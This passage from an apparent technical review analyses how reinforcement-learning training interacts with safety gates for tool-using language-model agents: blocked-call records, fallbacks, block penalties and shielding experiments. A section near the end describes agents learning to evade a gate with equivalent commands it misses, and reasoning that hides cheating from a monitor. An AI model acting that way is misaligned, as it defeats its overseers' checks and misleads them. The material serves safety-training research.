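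Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend the safe-action record only for off-policy methods, and in their control tasks it hurt PPO's training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) requires on-policy algorithms to store the action the agent proposed, and warns that an agent trained behind a filter may come to depend on it. In *FAITH* (2026), a safety-filtering method tested on humanoid robots, the PPO update likewise uses the probabilities of the proposed actions, along with the rewards from filtered episodes, and the task reward has no safety term. This is the naive record, which a language-model trainer also produces by default because the model's own tokens are already in the rollout.

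### Fallbacks for tool calls

Krasowski and colleagues found two general kinds of fallback in the control literature: a random choice among the safe actions and a failsafe controller that returns the system to safety. Neither transfers easily to a coding agent. Nobody can list all the safe shell commands, and a random harmless command would be useless. A designer is more likely to write fallbacks for particular kinds of call, and has at least four options.

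The simplest substitute is a no-op, which runs nothing and returns an empty result. This is safe, but an agent may mistake the empty result for success, because many shell commands print nothing when they succeed.

A read-only version of a blocked call keeps only the part that reads data. For example, the harness could turn a command that deletes files into one that lists them, or a database update into a query for the rows it would have changed. The agent gets accurate information, but the designer needs a reliable translation for each tool, and reading may itself be forbidden when the data are confidential.

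A dry run reports what the blocked call would have done without doing it. For example, some package managers can list the packages they would install. A dry run is often more informative than a read-only query, but one that contacts a remote server still breaks a rule against network access.

In a simulated success, the harness returns invented output indicating that the call worked. It must then keep later results consistent with that output, because the agent may import the library it supposedly installed or check that a deleted file is gone. If its next command fails, the agent may spend many turns looking for a mistake in its own work.

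### How the fallback changes the credit

In the example with eight rollouts, suppose the fallback is a no-op that leaves every outcome unchanged. Three of the four rollouts with the blocked download succeed and one fails, so the net push is 3 × 0.375 − 0.625 = +0.5. The naive record applies this push to the download command, so the agent becomes more likely to request the download even though the gate blocked it every time.

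The safe-action record applies the +0.5 to the substitute's text, which the model did not write. The mismatch in probability can be much larger here than in the three-action example, because the model may have been extremely unlikely to write the designer's replacement command at that point. A harness can cause this error by accident if it rewrites the call in the transcript and the trainer then treats all text in the agent's turns as written by the agent.

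The +0.5 holds only if the fallback does not affect which rollouts succeed. If a dry run gives the agent a useful hint and the fourth rollout succeeds as well, the group mean rises to 0.75 and the net push on the download becomes 4 × 0.25 = +1. If a simulated success misleads two of the agents that would have succeeded, so that only one of the four does, the mean falls to 0.375 and the push is 0.625 − 3 × 0.375 = −0.5. Under the naive record, a fallback therefore acts as an unplanned reward or punishment for the forbidden request. A helpful fallback trains the agent to request the forbidden action more often, even if only the hint is useful and the action itself is not.

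### Letting the model write its own substitute

A training system can avoid giving the model credit for text it didn't write by having the model write the replacement itself. Xu, Chen and Li (2026), in *CLEANER*, tested a method of this kind for Python code that fails to run. When the code produces an error, the system shows the error to the model and gives it up to three attempts at a correction. If one works, the system replaces the failed code in the history with the corrected code. It keeps the original reasoning if the two versions of the code are at least 50 per cent similar; otherwise it replaces the reasoning too. The model is then trained on the edited history, in which it seems to have succeeded on the first attempt.

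They trained two models with GRPO-style updates, rewarding only the final answer, and compared each with one trained the same way but without the editing. The scores below are percentages for a single attempt.

| Test | 4B model, unedited | 4B model, edited | 7B model, unedited | 7B model, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 66.7 | 72.7 | 40.2 | 44.6 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 59.4 | 67.1 | 27.3 | 31.0 |
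| GPQA (science) | 56.9 | 60.2 | 35.9 | 40.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 26.6 | 26.8 | 13.0 | 13.1 |

The smaller model kept most of its gain when Xu and colleagues switched off the editing for the test, scoring 72.1 and 64.6 on the two mathematics exams. It had evidently learned to make fewer errors itself. The researchers edited only 70 per cent of the larger model's rollouts, so that it would still see some errors and learn to recover from them.

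The editing doesn't fully restore the on-policy assumption, because the model wrote the correction after reading an error message that the edited history omits. Xu and colleagues recompute the correction's probability in the edited context, which makes the two sides of the training ratio consistent. But the samples still come from a model that had seen the error, so some of the bias described above should remain. The results suggest that this bias was tolerable in this setting, perhaps because the model's own correction is seldom as improbable as a command written by someone else.

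The team also tried to use the failed code by pairing each failed call with its correction and training the model to prefer the correction, which is close to the "both" record. This extra objective slightly improved the repair of individual snippets, but it didn't raise success on complex tasks and eventually made training collapse. The team suspects that the mistake was often in the reasoning before the call, which the objective didn't address.

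*CLEANER* deals with coding errors and doesn't test safety blocks, where the gate rejects the request itself. After a safety block, the edited history would train the model to begin with the first version that gets past the gate. That version may be a permitted alternative, but it may also be the forbidden download in disguise, and the edited history would no longer contain the refusal that showed something was wrong.

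### Telling the agent or hiding the swap

An agent in a grid world has little need to know that its action was replaced, and Alshiekh and colleagues note that it need not even know it has a shield. The next state shows the agent's position, and the best action from there doesn't depend on how it arrived. A language-model agent relies much more on its transcript, because it can't see most of the file system or database at any given moment. If it requests an installation and the harness silently runs something else, the transcript shows an installation that never happened.

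The agent's record of its own actions is then false, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that record. It may call functions from the missing library or tell the user in good faith that the library is installed. If the rollout succeeds anyway, the update reinforces this later text too. The harness could instead edit the call to match what it executed. The transcript would then describe the environment correctly, but it would show the agent making a decision it did not make.

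*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents cope with tools that silently do the wrong thing. It has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, which the agent finds by searching. In the blocked version, when the agent retrieves tools it needs, the environment replaces some of them. A replacement may return an explicit error, return a useless value without warning (such as a refund status of "tuna"), or do a related but different job. At least one route to the answer always stays open. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9 per cent of the tasks without blocking, about 30 per cent when a single route was left, and 11.36 per cent when that was the longest route.

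When Liu and colleagues blocked the same tools in different ways, all four models they compared were less accurate with silent failures than with explicit errors or misleading tools. Agents used the false value as an input to a later call in 42.2 per cent of cases after a silent failure, and in none after an explicit error. Part of this difference is to be expected, because an error message is hard to mistake for an input to the next tool. Even after an explicit error, some agents didn't give up the failed route and kept searching for tools that needed the missing result.

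*PlanBench-XL* tests models that are already trained, and its blocks imitate broken tools, not safety refusals. Its silent replacements return false values, so they are better evidence about simulated success than about a read-only fallback that returns real data. Still, a false "installed successfully" is at least as hard for an agent to detect as a false refund status, and probably harder, because it is exactly the message the agent expects.

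The harness can keep the transcript accurate by disclosing the swap, for example with a note that it blocked the update and ran a query instead. This reveals something about the gate's rules, which the agent could use to comply or to look for a gap, but it also lets the agent plan from what actually happened.

*MENTOR* (2026), a shield for tool-using language models, leaves the substitute action to the agent. When it blocks a call, it executes nothing and returns the rule that the call broke and a suggested call. For example, if the agent has skipped a required distance check, the shield can suggest running that check first. If a training environment worked this way, an agent that took the suggestion would write the safe call itself after reading the message, so the trainer could credit that call without breaking the on-policy assumption. But the blocked call would still be in the rollout,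 and if the suggestions helped the agent succeed, the outcome reward would reinforce the blocked call too.

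## Giving a negative reward for the blocked call

When blocked calls occur mostly in successful rollouts, the outcome reward makes them more likely, and a helpful fallback or suggestion can strengthen this effect. A block penalty counteracts this by subtracting reward whenever the gate blocks a call. Whether it succeeds depends on how large the penalty is relative to the credit the call would otherwise receive, and on which of the agent's tokens it applies to.

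### A penalty on the step or on the rollout

A designer can attach the penalty p to the step at which the gate refuses the call:

r′ₜ = rₜ − p if the gate blocks the call at step t, and r′ₜ = rₜ otherwise

Or the designer can subtract it from the reward for the whole rollout:

R′ᵢ = Rᵢ − p·bᵢ

Here bᵢ is 1 if rollout i contains a blocked call and 0 if it doesn't. Replacing bᵢ with the number of blocked calls penalizes the agent for each one.

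In PPO, a step penalty falls roughly where it should. It counts against the call and, less strongly, against the text that led up to it, but not against anything the agent wrote after the refusal. GRPO uses a single advantage for the whole rollout, so a trainer normally adds all the penalties into one total, and the code that fixed the bug is penalized as much as the attempted download.

### The break-even penalty

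In the example with eight rollouts, four contain the blocked download. A whole-rollout penalty lowers the reward of each of these by p, which lowers the group mean by 4p/8 and leaves it at 0.625 − p/2. The advantages of the rollouts with the call become

success: (1 − p) − (0.625 − p/2) = 0.375 − p/2

failure: (0 − p) − (0.625 − p/2) = −0.625 − p/2

Three of the four succeed and one fails, so the net push on the call is

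3(0.375 − p/2) + (−0.625 − p/2) = 0.5 − 2p

This is zero at p = 0.25. A smaller penalty leaves the call growing more likely, only more slowly than before.

The break-even value equals the difference in success rate between rollouts with the call (75 per cent) and rollouts without it (50 per cent), and this holds in general. Suppose k of the G rollouts in a group contain the call and succeed at rate q₁, while the others succeed at rate q₀. The same steps give

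net push = [k(G − k)/G] × (q₁ − q₀ − p)

The factor in brackets is positive whenever some rollouts contain the call and others don't, so the sign depends only on whether p exceeds q₁ − q₀. But if every rollout contains the call, the factor is zero. All eight rollouts receive the same penalty, and subtracting the baseline cancels it, so a penalty applied once to the whole rollout can't discourage a call that the agent makes in every attempt at a task.

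A designer can avoid this by subtracting p from the advantage of the call's own tokens after the trainer has compared the rollouts. The net push in the example is then 0.5 − 4p, which is zero at p = 0.125. The net push stays negative if all eight rollouts contain the call, and the penalty doesn't reduce the advantage of the tokens that fix the bug.

A single penalty for all tasks will be too small for some and needlessly large for others. Suppose p is 0.25 for every task. On a task where all four rollouts with the call succeed and only one of the other four does, the net push is 2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = +1, so the agent learns to make the forbidden call despite the penalty. On a task where both kinds of rollout succeed half the time, any penalty above zero would be enough. A needlessly large penalty is harmful because it applies to the whole rollout, including the good actions. If p were 1 in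 the original example, the group mean would fall to 0.125. An agent that made the call, accepted the refusal and fixed the bug would have an advantage of −0.125, the same as an agent that never made the call and failed.

It would be hard to measure, for each task, the difference in success rate between rollouts with and without the call and set the penalty just above it. If the call has no effect and half of all rollouts succeed, the difference between four rollouts with the call and four without it still has a standard deviation of about 0.35. A penalty of 0.1 is smaller than the chance difference in a typical group. It can work only because chance differences cancel over many updates and the penalty doesn't. In the long run, the penalty has to exceed any lasting advantage of making the call, for instance because the gate misses one download in ten or because its refusals contain useful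 hints.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the effective penalty vary even more. With p = 0.1, the net push in the original example is +0.3 before the division and about +0.63 after it. If all eight rollouts solve an easier task, four of them after a blocked call, the rewards are 0.9 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.05, and each rollout with the call has an advantage of −1. The net push is then −4, and it would be the same with a penalty of 0.01. A similar amplification explains why the model of Wang and colleagues learned so much about formatting from groups in which every rollout failed. By the same arithmetic, a small block penalty acts most strongly on tasks that the agent always or never solves, and most weakly on tasks with mixed results, the only ones where the outcome reward can favour the forbidden call.

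### When the penalty stops exploration

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, compared penalties of different sizes with masking, which sets the probability of invalid actions to practically zero before the policy chooses. This masking is unrelated to the loss mask. They trained PPO agents to harvest resources in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game. An agent earns one point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it back to base. At every step, it must pick the map cell of the unit to command, and usually only two cells are valid. A random choice is valid one time in eight on the smallest map and about one time in 290 on the largest.

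The table gives the average return over four runs at the end of training. The last column is for agents that trained with the mask and then played without it.

| Map | No penalty | −0.01 | −0.1 | −1 | Masking | Mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 30.25 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 33.53 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 25.93 |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40 | 17.32 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 40 | 17.37 |

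On the smallest map, the result depends heavily on the size of the penalty. An untrained agent picks an invalid cell seven times in eight, so with a penalty of 1 it loses about 175 points over a 200-step episode, far more than the 40 it could earn by harvesting. With a penalty of 0.01 it loses less than 2 points, and the agent learned the whole task.

None of the penalties worked on the larger maps, but training without a penalty did not work either, so the main obstacle there was the rarity of valid actions. Agents with a mask found their first reward within 0.1 per cent of their training time, whereas agents with a penalty of 1 took 3.43 per cent on the 10 × 10 map.

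Most of the penalized agents learned to avoid invalid cells. On the larger maps, with one exception, they hardly ever picked an invalid cell by the end, although they harvested next to nothing. Without a penalty, the agents learned neither to avoid invalid cells nor to harvest. On the largest map, they picked an invalid cell in about 198 of their roughly 200 actions per episode.

The masked agents learned the task but did not learn to avoid invalid actions. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask, these agents picked an empty or otherwise invalid cell between 129 and 165 times per episode on the three larger maps. Masking sets the gradient of an invalid action's score to zero, so training had not taught them to avoid it. Their returns on those maps were still far higher than those of the penalized agents. Huang and Ontañón also tried sampling from the masked probabilities while computing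 the update from the unmasked ones. A similar mismatch arises when a trainer credits a substitute action. Returns stayed high, but the policy changed much more between updates.

Masking has limited use for a tool-using agent. A harness can leave a forbidden tool off the agent's list, but it can't list every shell command that the gate would refuse. Partial masks may also help little. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) found that masking an action's type but not its parameters had little impact on agents trained on the full game, whereas a full mask helped considerably.

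A pretrained language model starts in a better position than these agents because most of its tool calls are valid from the outset, so an occasional penalty probably won't stop it from exploring. The risk returns if refusals are frequent and each one is penalized. At 0.1 per refusal, an agent that begins training with 20 blocked calls per rollout loses 2 points, twice what a success earns in the running example, and the quickest way to recover them is to make fewer tool calls of any kind.

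### Suppressing the call where the agent needs it

A penalty can also make an action less likely where it is permitted. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, using the example of an agent that must walk right along a corridor to a staircase and then descend. In the corridor, "descend" does nothing, so training makes "right" more likely and "descend" less likely. The network uses the same weights everywhere, so "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase, and the agent hardly ever tries it when it gets there.

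Their theorem assumes that the policy gives each action a a score

z_a(s) = φ(s) · w_a

and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The vector φ(s) holds the features by which the network represents state s, and the weights w_a are the same for all states. Let s* be a state where a is valid but which the agent has not visited, and let all n actions be equally likely there at the start. The theorem has two conditions:

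1. In every state visited so far, a is invalid and worth less than the best valid action by some margin.
2. The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states, in the sense that φ(s*) · E[c(s) φ(s)] > 0. Here c(s) = π(a | s) |A(s, a)|, the probability of the action times the size of its (negative) advantage.

Each update then lowers the score of a at s* by

κ = η φ(s*) · E[c(s) φ(s)]

where η is the learning rate. If these reductions add up to K over T updates, then

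π_T(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

The probability therefore falls exponentially in K. With 43 actions, a total of 5.4 lowers it from 0.023 to 0.0001. Many trainers add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy varied, but this guarantees only that the probability stays at or above exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ))), where r_max is the largest reward and β the weight of the bonus. With r_max = 1, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that bound is e^(−10,000), which is too small to help in practice.

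Zabounidis and colleagues observed the effect in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Without a mask, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. In a corridor task from MiniHack, the probability of opening an adjacent door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. Masked agents kept both probabilities at roughly 0.5 or higher. Suppression mostly slowed training in these games, since the unmasked agents recovered once they had reached enough staircases. With the largest architecture, their final return in Craftax was 43.9, close to the masked agents' 45.6.

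To check the second condition, the researchers correlated the network's features in states where an action was valid with its features in states where the action was invalid. The correlation was about 0.8 or higher in masked agents, but only about 0.3 for "descend" in unmasked agents, where suppression occurs. The researchers regard this lower correlation as a by-product of the suppression. The theorem also uses a slightly different quantity from a correlation, and it treats the features as fixed, although a real network changes them during training. The measurements make the mechanism plausible, but the fall in the probabilities is the stronger evidence.

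An invalid action in Craftax does nothing and earns zero reward, so suppression arose there without a penalty. The wasted step alone made the action worse than its alternatives. A penalty makes the advantage more negative, which increases c(s) and therefore κ, so it should speed up suppression.

For a language-model agent, the analogous case is a command that the gate blocks in one context and the agent needs in another. For example, a gate may block the deletion of a directory in the user's home folder, while a build task may require deleting a directory of old files in the project. By inference, penalties for the command in the home folder would also suppress it in the project. The second condition probably holds, since both contexts are coding sessions and the commands share most of their tokens. The first condition may not hold, because a forbidden call that tends to appear in successful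 rollouts can have a positive advantage, and training would then make the call more likely in both contexts through the shared weights. A language model also doesn't start with equal probabilities, and it can read a rule stating where the command is allowed.

The theorem covers only the period before the agent first visits s*, so a designer who penalizes a command can include tasks in which the same command is permitted and necessary. Successes on those tasks push the command's probability back up. Zabounidis and colleagues tested a different remedy, training the network to predict which actions were valid alongside its main task. The correlation fell to about 0.4, and agents that used these predictions in place of the true mask scored 43.2 in Craftax. Agents without this training scored −0.9 when they lost the true mask. Training a language model to predict which calls the gate would refuse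 might also help it distinguish contexts where a call is allowed from those where it is blocked, but these experiments did not test that.

### Penalty sizes in language-model training

Recent penalties for language-model agents are mostly small and mostly target faulty calls. *RETROAGENT* (Zhu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to plan how to synthesize a molecule from commercially available chemicals. A complete route receives a reward of 1, with deductions for long searches and deep routes, and a failure receives −1. Each turn with a tool error or without a valid call subtracts 0.05, but the formula applies this deduction only to completed routes. An agent that never makes a valid call receives −1.5.

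Success and failure are 2 points apart, so one faulty turn offsets a difference in success rate of at most 2.5 percentage points. If no other deductions apply, a success with fewer than 40 faulty turns scores higher than a failure. A penalty this small still leaves the agent free to try things. But a failed attempt scores the same with 20 faulty turns as with one.

Wang and colleagues used a format penalty of 0.1. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports subtracting 0.1 from the reward for every format error, with a floor of zero. Its developers introduced this penalty after training had collapsed into malformed calls. If a success earns 1, ten errors reduce the reward to zero and further errors have no effect. The penalty also has no effect on a failed rollout that already scores zero.

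A mild penalty can fail to stop the behavior it targets. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that when developers penalized minor errors only mildly, a small model kept adding unwanted text and making extra tool calls to hedge its answers, because redundant calls still earned a small reward. The developers then switched to giving such outputs no reward.

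None of these figures is a good guide to the right penalty for a forbidden call. The break-even penalty for a malformed call is usually zero or negative, so almost any penalty exceeds it. But a penalty of 0.05 or 0.1 could be well below break-even for a forbidden call that sometimes gets through.

### Drifting away from tools

An agent can avoid every block penalty by not using tools. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, warn that strong penalties on tool use early in training may lead agents to avoid tools instead of learning when tools help. They describe this as a risk of earlier methods and did not measure it, but they found lower accuracy when they made their own penalty too strong.

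Their method reduces the reward for unnecessary tool calls according to how hard the task is. If d is the share of rollouts that fail and a rollout makes c calls where the leanest successful one made c_min, its reward R becomes

R′ = [d + (1 − d) exp(−β(c − c_min))] × R

Here β sets the penalty's strength. With β = 1 and two calls too many, a successful rollout keeps 91 per cent of its reward on a task that nine in ten rollouts fail, but only 22 per cent on a task that nine in ten solve. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the full method cut tool calls on a seven-billion-parameter model by 18 per cent and raised average performance by 7 per cent. Some of the gain came from parts of the method other than the penalty.

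This scaling suits calls that are merely wasteful. It would be a poor choice for forbidden calls, because it would penalize them least on hard tasks, where an agent has the most to gain from breaking a rule.

Tool use can also deteriorate without a penalty. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) traces this to how multi-turn GRPO assigns credit. If failed rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones, the total credit on tool calls is negative, even when most rollouts succeed. Models tend to retry after an error, and retries are more common in failed rollouts, so these rollouts accumulate calls. Averaging the loss over all tokens gives these long rollouts extra weight. In the experiments, this weighting turned the credit on tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6 per cent of batches. The share of rollouts that used tools stayed broadly stable, but fewer of the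 calls ran successfully, and accuracy fell.

The same thing can happen to a blocked call. In the example with eight rollouts, suppose the failed agent requests the download five times instead of once. Without any penalty, the net push on the call is 3 × 0.375 − 5 × 0.625 = −2, down from +0.5. A designer who sees blocked calls decline might credit the penalty when the retries caused the decline. The retries may also lower the probability of permitted calls the agent made in the same failed rollout.

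The researchers raised the advantages of tool-call tokens within each group until their average was no longer negative, and combined this with two other changes. With these changes, mean accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 4.61 percentage points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 3.61 points for a 3-billion-parameter one. In an environment with a gate, this correction could cancel the penalty for blocked calls, since it raises the advantages of forbidden calls along with the rest. A designer who wanted both the correction and the penalty would have to exclude blocked calls from the correction.

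Agents may also settle on calls that are safe but useless. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) describes a model trained with a reward for individual steps that ended up making one call per question, always to the only tool that never returned an empty result. Having tools gave it no advantage. A penalty for each blocked call could have a similar effect by favouring calls the gate never blocks. Counting tool calls would not reveal the problem, so a developer would need to check whether the calls still contribute to the answers.

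### When the agent learns to avoid detection

A block penalty applies only to attempts the gate detects. If an agent attempts a forbidden action f times per rollout, and the gate catches a share d of the attempts and penalizes each by p, the expected penalty per rollout is p × f × d. The agent can reduce it by making fewer attempts or by getting caught less often, and the same reduction has the same effect on the reward either way.

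Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that this can happen with language models. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks in which it could cheat, while another model checked its reasoning for signs of cheating. After enough training with a penalty for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model still cheated often, but its reasoning no longer showed it. They recommend against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning itself, even if the model performs somewhat worse as a result, so that the reasoning remains useful for monitoring.

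A defender of block penalties can reply that a rule-based gate checks only the call, not the model's stated reasons. Hiding an intention doesn't get a forbidden command past such a gate, so the agent has to change its actions to avoid the penalty. If the gate catches every forbidden call, d is 1, and fewer detections must mean fewer attempts.

The reply holds only for commands the gate catches. A rule that matches the text of a command may miss another command with the same effect, and an agent that uses the second command receives no penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't affect the choice between complying and evading the gate, which still depends on the outcome reward.

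A falling intervention rate is weak evidence that a block penalty is working, because the agent may have learned to avoid detection by the gate. A better test uses a second check that has no influence on the reward, such as an audit of which files and network addresses the agent reached. If the gate blocks fewer calls and the audit finds no increase in forbidden effects, the agent has probably changed its behaviour. If the designer adds the audit's findings to the penalty, the agent can learn to avoid detection by the audit too.

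## Experiments that compare punishing the agent with replacing its action

Several groups in safe reinforcement learning have compared penalties with replacement in simulators. The simulators provide an independent check on the agent's behaviour because they record every collision or broken limit, whether or not a shield is running. A designer can use both methods at once, since a penalty changes the reward while replacement changes the action that the environment executes. Most of the experiments include a combined version, and none involves a language model.

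The experiments measure three things that are easy to confuse. The reward with the shield running shows how well the agent and the shield do the task together, but an agent that earns a high reward this way can still fail as soon as the shield is removed. The intervention rate shows how often the agent still proposes something unsafe. The agent's behaviour after researchers remove the shield shows how much of the safety rule it has learned.

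### The main experiments

Most of the evidence comes from four studies. Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shield on a robot in two grid worlds. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Krasowski and colleagues used a pendulum that the agent must balance and a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that must hover in place. *Safety Filtering While Training* also uses a quadrotor, which has to fly a figure of eight, first in simulation and then in reality.

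| Study | Algorithm | Penalty | Training runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Tabular Q-learning | A punishment for each unsafe proposal | Not stated |
| Könighofer and colleagues | Deep Q-learning | 100 points for each action the shield blocks | Not stated |
| Krasowski and colleagues | DQN, TD3, SAC and two versions of PPO | A constant amount per intervention | 10 |
| *Safety Filtering While Training* | PPO | Proportional to the squared size of the correction | 5 |

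DQN is Q-learning with a neural network. TD3 and SAC are off-policy algorithms for continuous actions, such as the amount of thrust. PPO is on-policy, and the two versions differ in whether the actions are continuous or discrete.

### Reward with the shield running

In the grid worlds, the robot has to visit coloured regions in a given order without hitting a wall. The larger world, with 15 × 9 cells, also contains an opponent that circles the centre. Only the shield with three ranked proposals and no penalty found the best path there. Versions with a penalty or with a single proposal settled on worse paths.

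The penalty can't have changed which path is best. In tabular Q-learning, the value of a state depends on its best action. The penalty lowers the value of unsafe proposals, but these were never worth more than the best safe action, because the shield executes a safe action in their place. With enough exploration, every version should therefore find the best path.

The penalized agents probably learned too slowly or stopped exploring too soon. With three ranked proposals and no penalty, the agent makes up to four updates per step, each with a real reward, whereas from a penalized update it learns only that an action is unsafe. This would also explain why a single proposal without a penalty was not enough. In the smaller 9 × 9 world, an agent with three ranked proposals and penalties did reach the highest reward. The agent that fell short there had large penalties and no shield.

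In Snake, each player tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before the opponent does, and loses by crashing. Before the agent's snake reaches a crossing, the shield calculates the probability of a collision over the next several steps for each corridor and blocks the corridors that are too risky. A strict version blocked corridors with a risk above 1 per cent, and a permissive version blocked only those above 50 per cent. The agent chose among the remaining corridors, so this was masking rather than replacement in the narrow sense. The penalty was also unusual, because the agent lost 100 points for every blocked corridor at a crossing, whether or not it would have chosen that corridor.

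All the shielded agents earned more during training than the unshielded one. The agent with a permissive shield and a penalty did slightly better than the agent with a strict shield and no feedback. When both shields came with a penalty, the strict one did slightly worse than the permissive one. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the strict shield kept the agent away from apples at the slightest risk, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

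The quadrotor study by Krasowski and colleagues gives the most detailed comparison. The table shows results for trained agents with the shield still running and replacing each unsafe action with a random safe one. The first number is the reward (closer to zero is better), and the number in brackets is the intervention rate.

| Algorithm | Naive record | Block penalty | Safe-action record | Both |
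|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.36 (41%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.38 (32%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (6%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.16 (5%) |

DQN scored between −0.05 and −0.07 with every record and hardly ever triggered the shield.

Replacement with a penalty gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate when averaged over the five algorithms, and it is the study's main recommendation. But almost all of the gain in reward came from continuous PPO. The other four algorithms had an average reward of about −0.13 with or without the penalty. Recording the safe action also did harm only with PPO, the one on-policy algorithm in the study.

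The penalty mattered more when the shield replaced actions with those of a fixed failsafe controller rather than with random safe actions. It improved the reward of discrete PPO from −0.34 to −0.19, of TD3 from −0.26 to −0.20 and of SAC from −0.21 to −0.17, while continuous PPO got slightly worse. With random replacement on the pendulum, the choice of what to record made little difference. Every algorithm scored between about −0.06 and −0.13, and the shield intervened on at most 1 per cent of steps.

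In *Safety Filtering While Training*, the drone earns up to 1 point per step for staying close to a moving target, so a perfect 250-step simulated flight earns 250 points. The target's path extends slightly beyond the area where the drone is allowed to fly, so the drone has to break a safety limit to follow it exactly. Similarly, a coding agent may earn more by making a forbidden call.

The researchers trained some agents without the filter, in some cases with a penalty for actual violations, and others with the filter and a penalty for corrections. They tested all of them with the filter on. The best agent trained with the filter earned 214.1, about 2 per cent more than the 210.3 earned by the best agent trained without it. During training, agents without the filter broke a limit on 67 to 83 per cent of steps, compared with about 0.2 per cent for agents with it.

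The filtered agents also began each episode only in states from which the filter could keep the drone safe. The researchers tested the separate effects of the filter, the penalty and these safe starting states. The filter nearly eliminated violations when combined with safe starts, the penalty raised the return and made the flight smoother, and the safe starts made learning faster. Combining all three gave the best return. The combined method reached 80 per cent of its final return ten times faster than ordinary training, although each simulated training step took about five times as long.

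On the real drone, again with the filter on, a perfect flight would have earned a reward of 375. Controllers trained with the filter and a moderate penalty averaged 316.1 over five flights. Those trained with only a penalty for violations averaged 311.7, and those trained with neither averaged 263.5. Training with a well-chosen penalty alone therefore gave nearly the same final reward as training with both a penalty and action replacement.

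More recent comparisons also show that replacement need not reduce the final reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that SAC eventually performed as well with a safety filter as without one, if the filter was permissive enough. With the same amount of training, constrained policy optimization, a competing method that tries to keep expected violations below a limit, earned substantially less reward on one of the paper's two tasks. It did not converge on the figure-of-eight task.

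Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compared PPO agents with and without a shielding mask in two grid worlds, using five runs per setting. In one world, an agent lost 1 point for slipping into lava. The unshielded agent learned to reach the goal fairly reliably but kept falling in throughout training. In the other world, an adversary patrolled the grid, and an agent lost 1 point when caught. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, whereas the shielded agent soon reached the goal consistently. The agents lost points for harm, not for blocked proposals, so the results favour preventing harm over punishing it afterwards but don't show whether adding a penalty for blocked proposals would have improved the results.

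### How often the shield has to intervene

How much a penalty lowers the intervention rate depends heavily on the fallback. In the quadrotor experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, adding a penalty reduced interventions from about 8 per cent of steps to about 6 per cent with random replacement, and from 20 per cent to about 4 per cent with the failsafe controller. These figures are averages over the five algorithms.

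The difference may be because a competent fixed fallback gives the agent no reason to avoid proposing unsafe actions, while a random fallback often lowers its reward. If so, a designer who gives a coding agent a helpful fallback would need a penalty more than a designer who returns an empty result.

Low intervention rates often went with high rewards in the quadrotor experiments, but not always. For continuous PPO with the failsafe controller, the penalty reduced the intervention rate from 27 to 8 per cent, but the reward also fell, from −0.27 to −0.31.

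Krasowski and colleagues also tested action projection, which executes the safe action closest to the proposed one. It led to far more interventions than random replacement. With SAC, the shield intervened on about half of all steps under projection, compared with 5 per cent under replacement. The nearest safe action lies on the boundary of the safe set, and the researchers observed that executing it often leaves few safe actions for the next step. A few unsafe proposals in a row can therefore leave the agent with almost no safe actions.

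They found the safe-action record more useful with projection, where the executed action stays close to the proposed one. However, it did not help PPO in their results for trained agents. Both versions scored −0.44 with the safe-action record, compared with −0.31 and −0.34 with the naive record.

*Safety Filtering While Training* measures a related problem called chattering, in which a controller repeatedly tries to cross a limit and the filter repeatedly stops it. This makes the drone's motor commands change abruptly from one step to the next. A measure of these changes averaged 16.4 for agents that trained with neither filter nor penalty. With the filter, the average fell from 9.4 under the weakest penalty to 3.0 under the strongest. A coding agent similarly wastes steps when it keeps sending variations of a refused command.

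### What happens after the shield is removed

To test what their Snake agents had learned, Könighofer and colleagues let them play without the shield. The table shows wins in 1,000 games for agents that had trained with a reward for trapping the opponent, which encourages risky play. The last column shows how many games the same agents won with a strict shield during the test.

| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
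|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no feedback | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, penalty | 741 | 925 |

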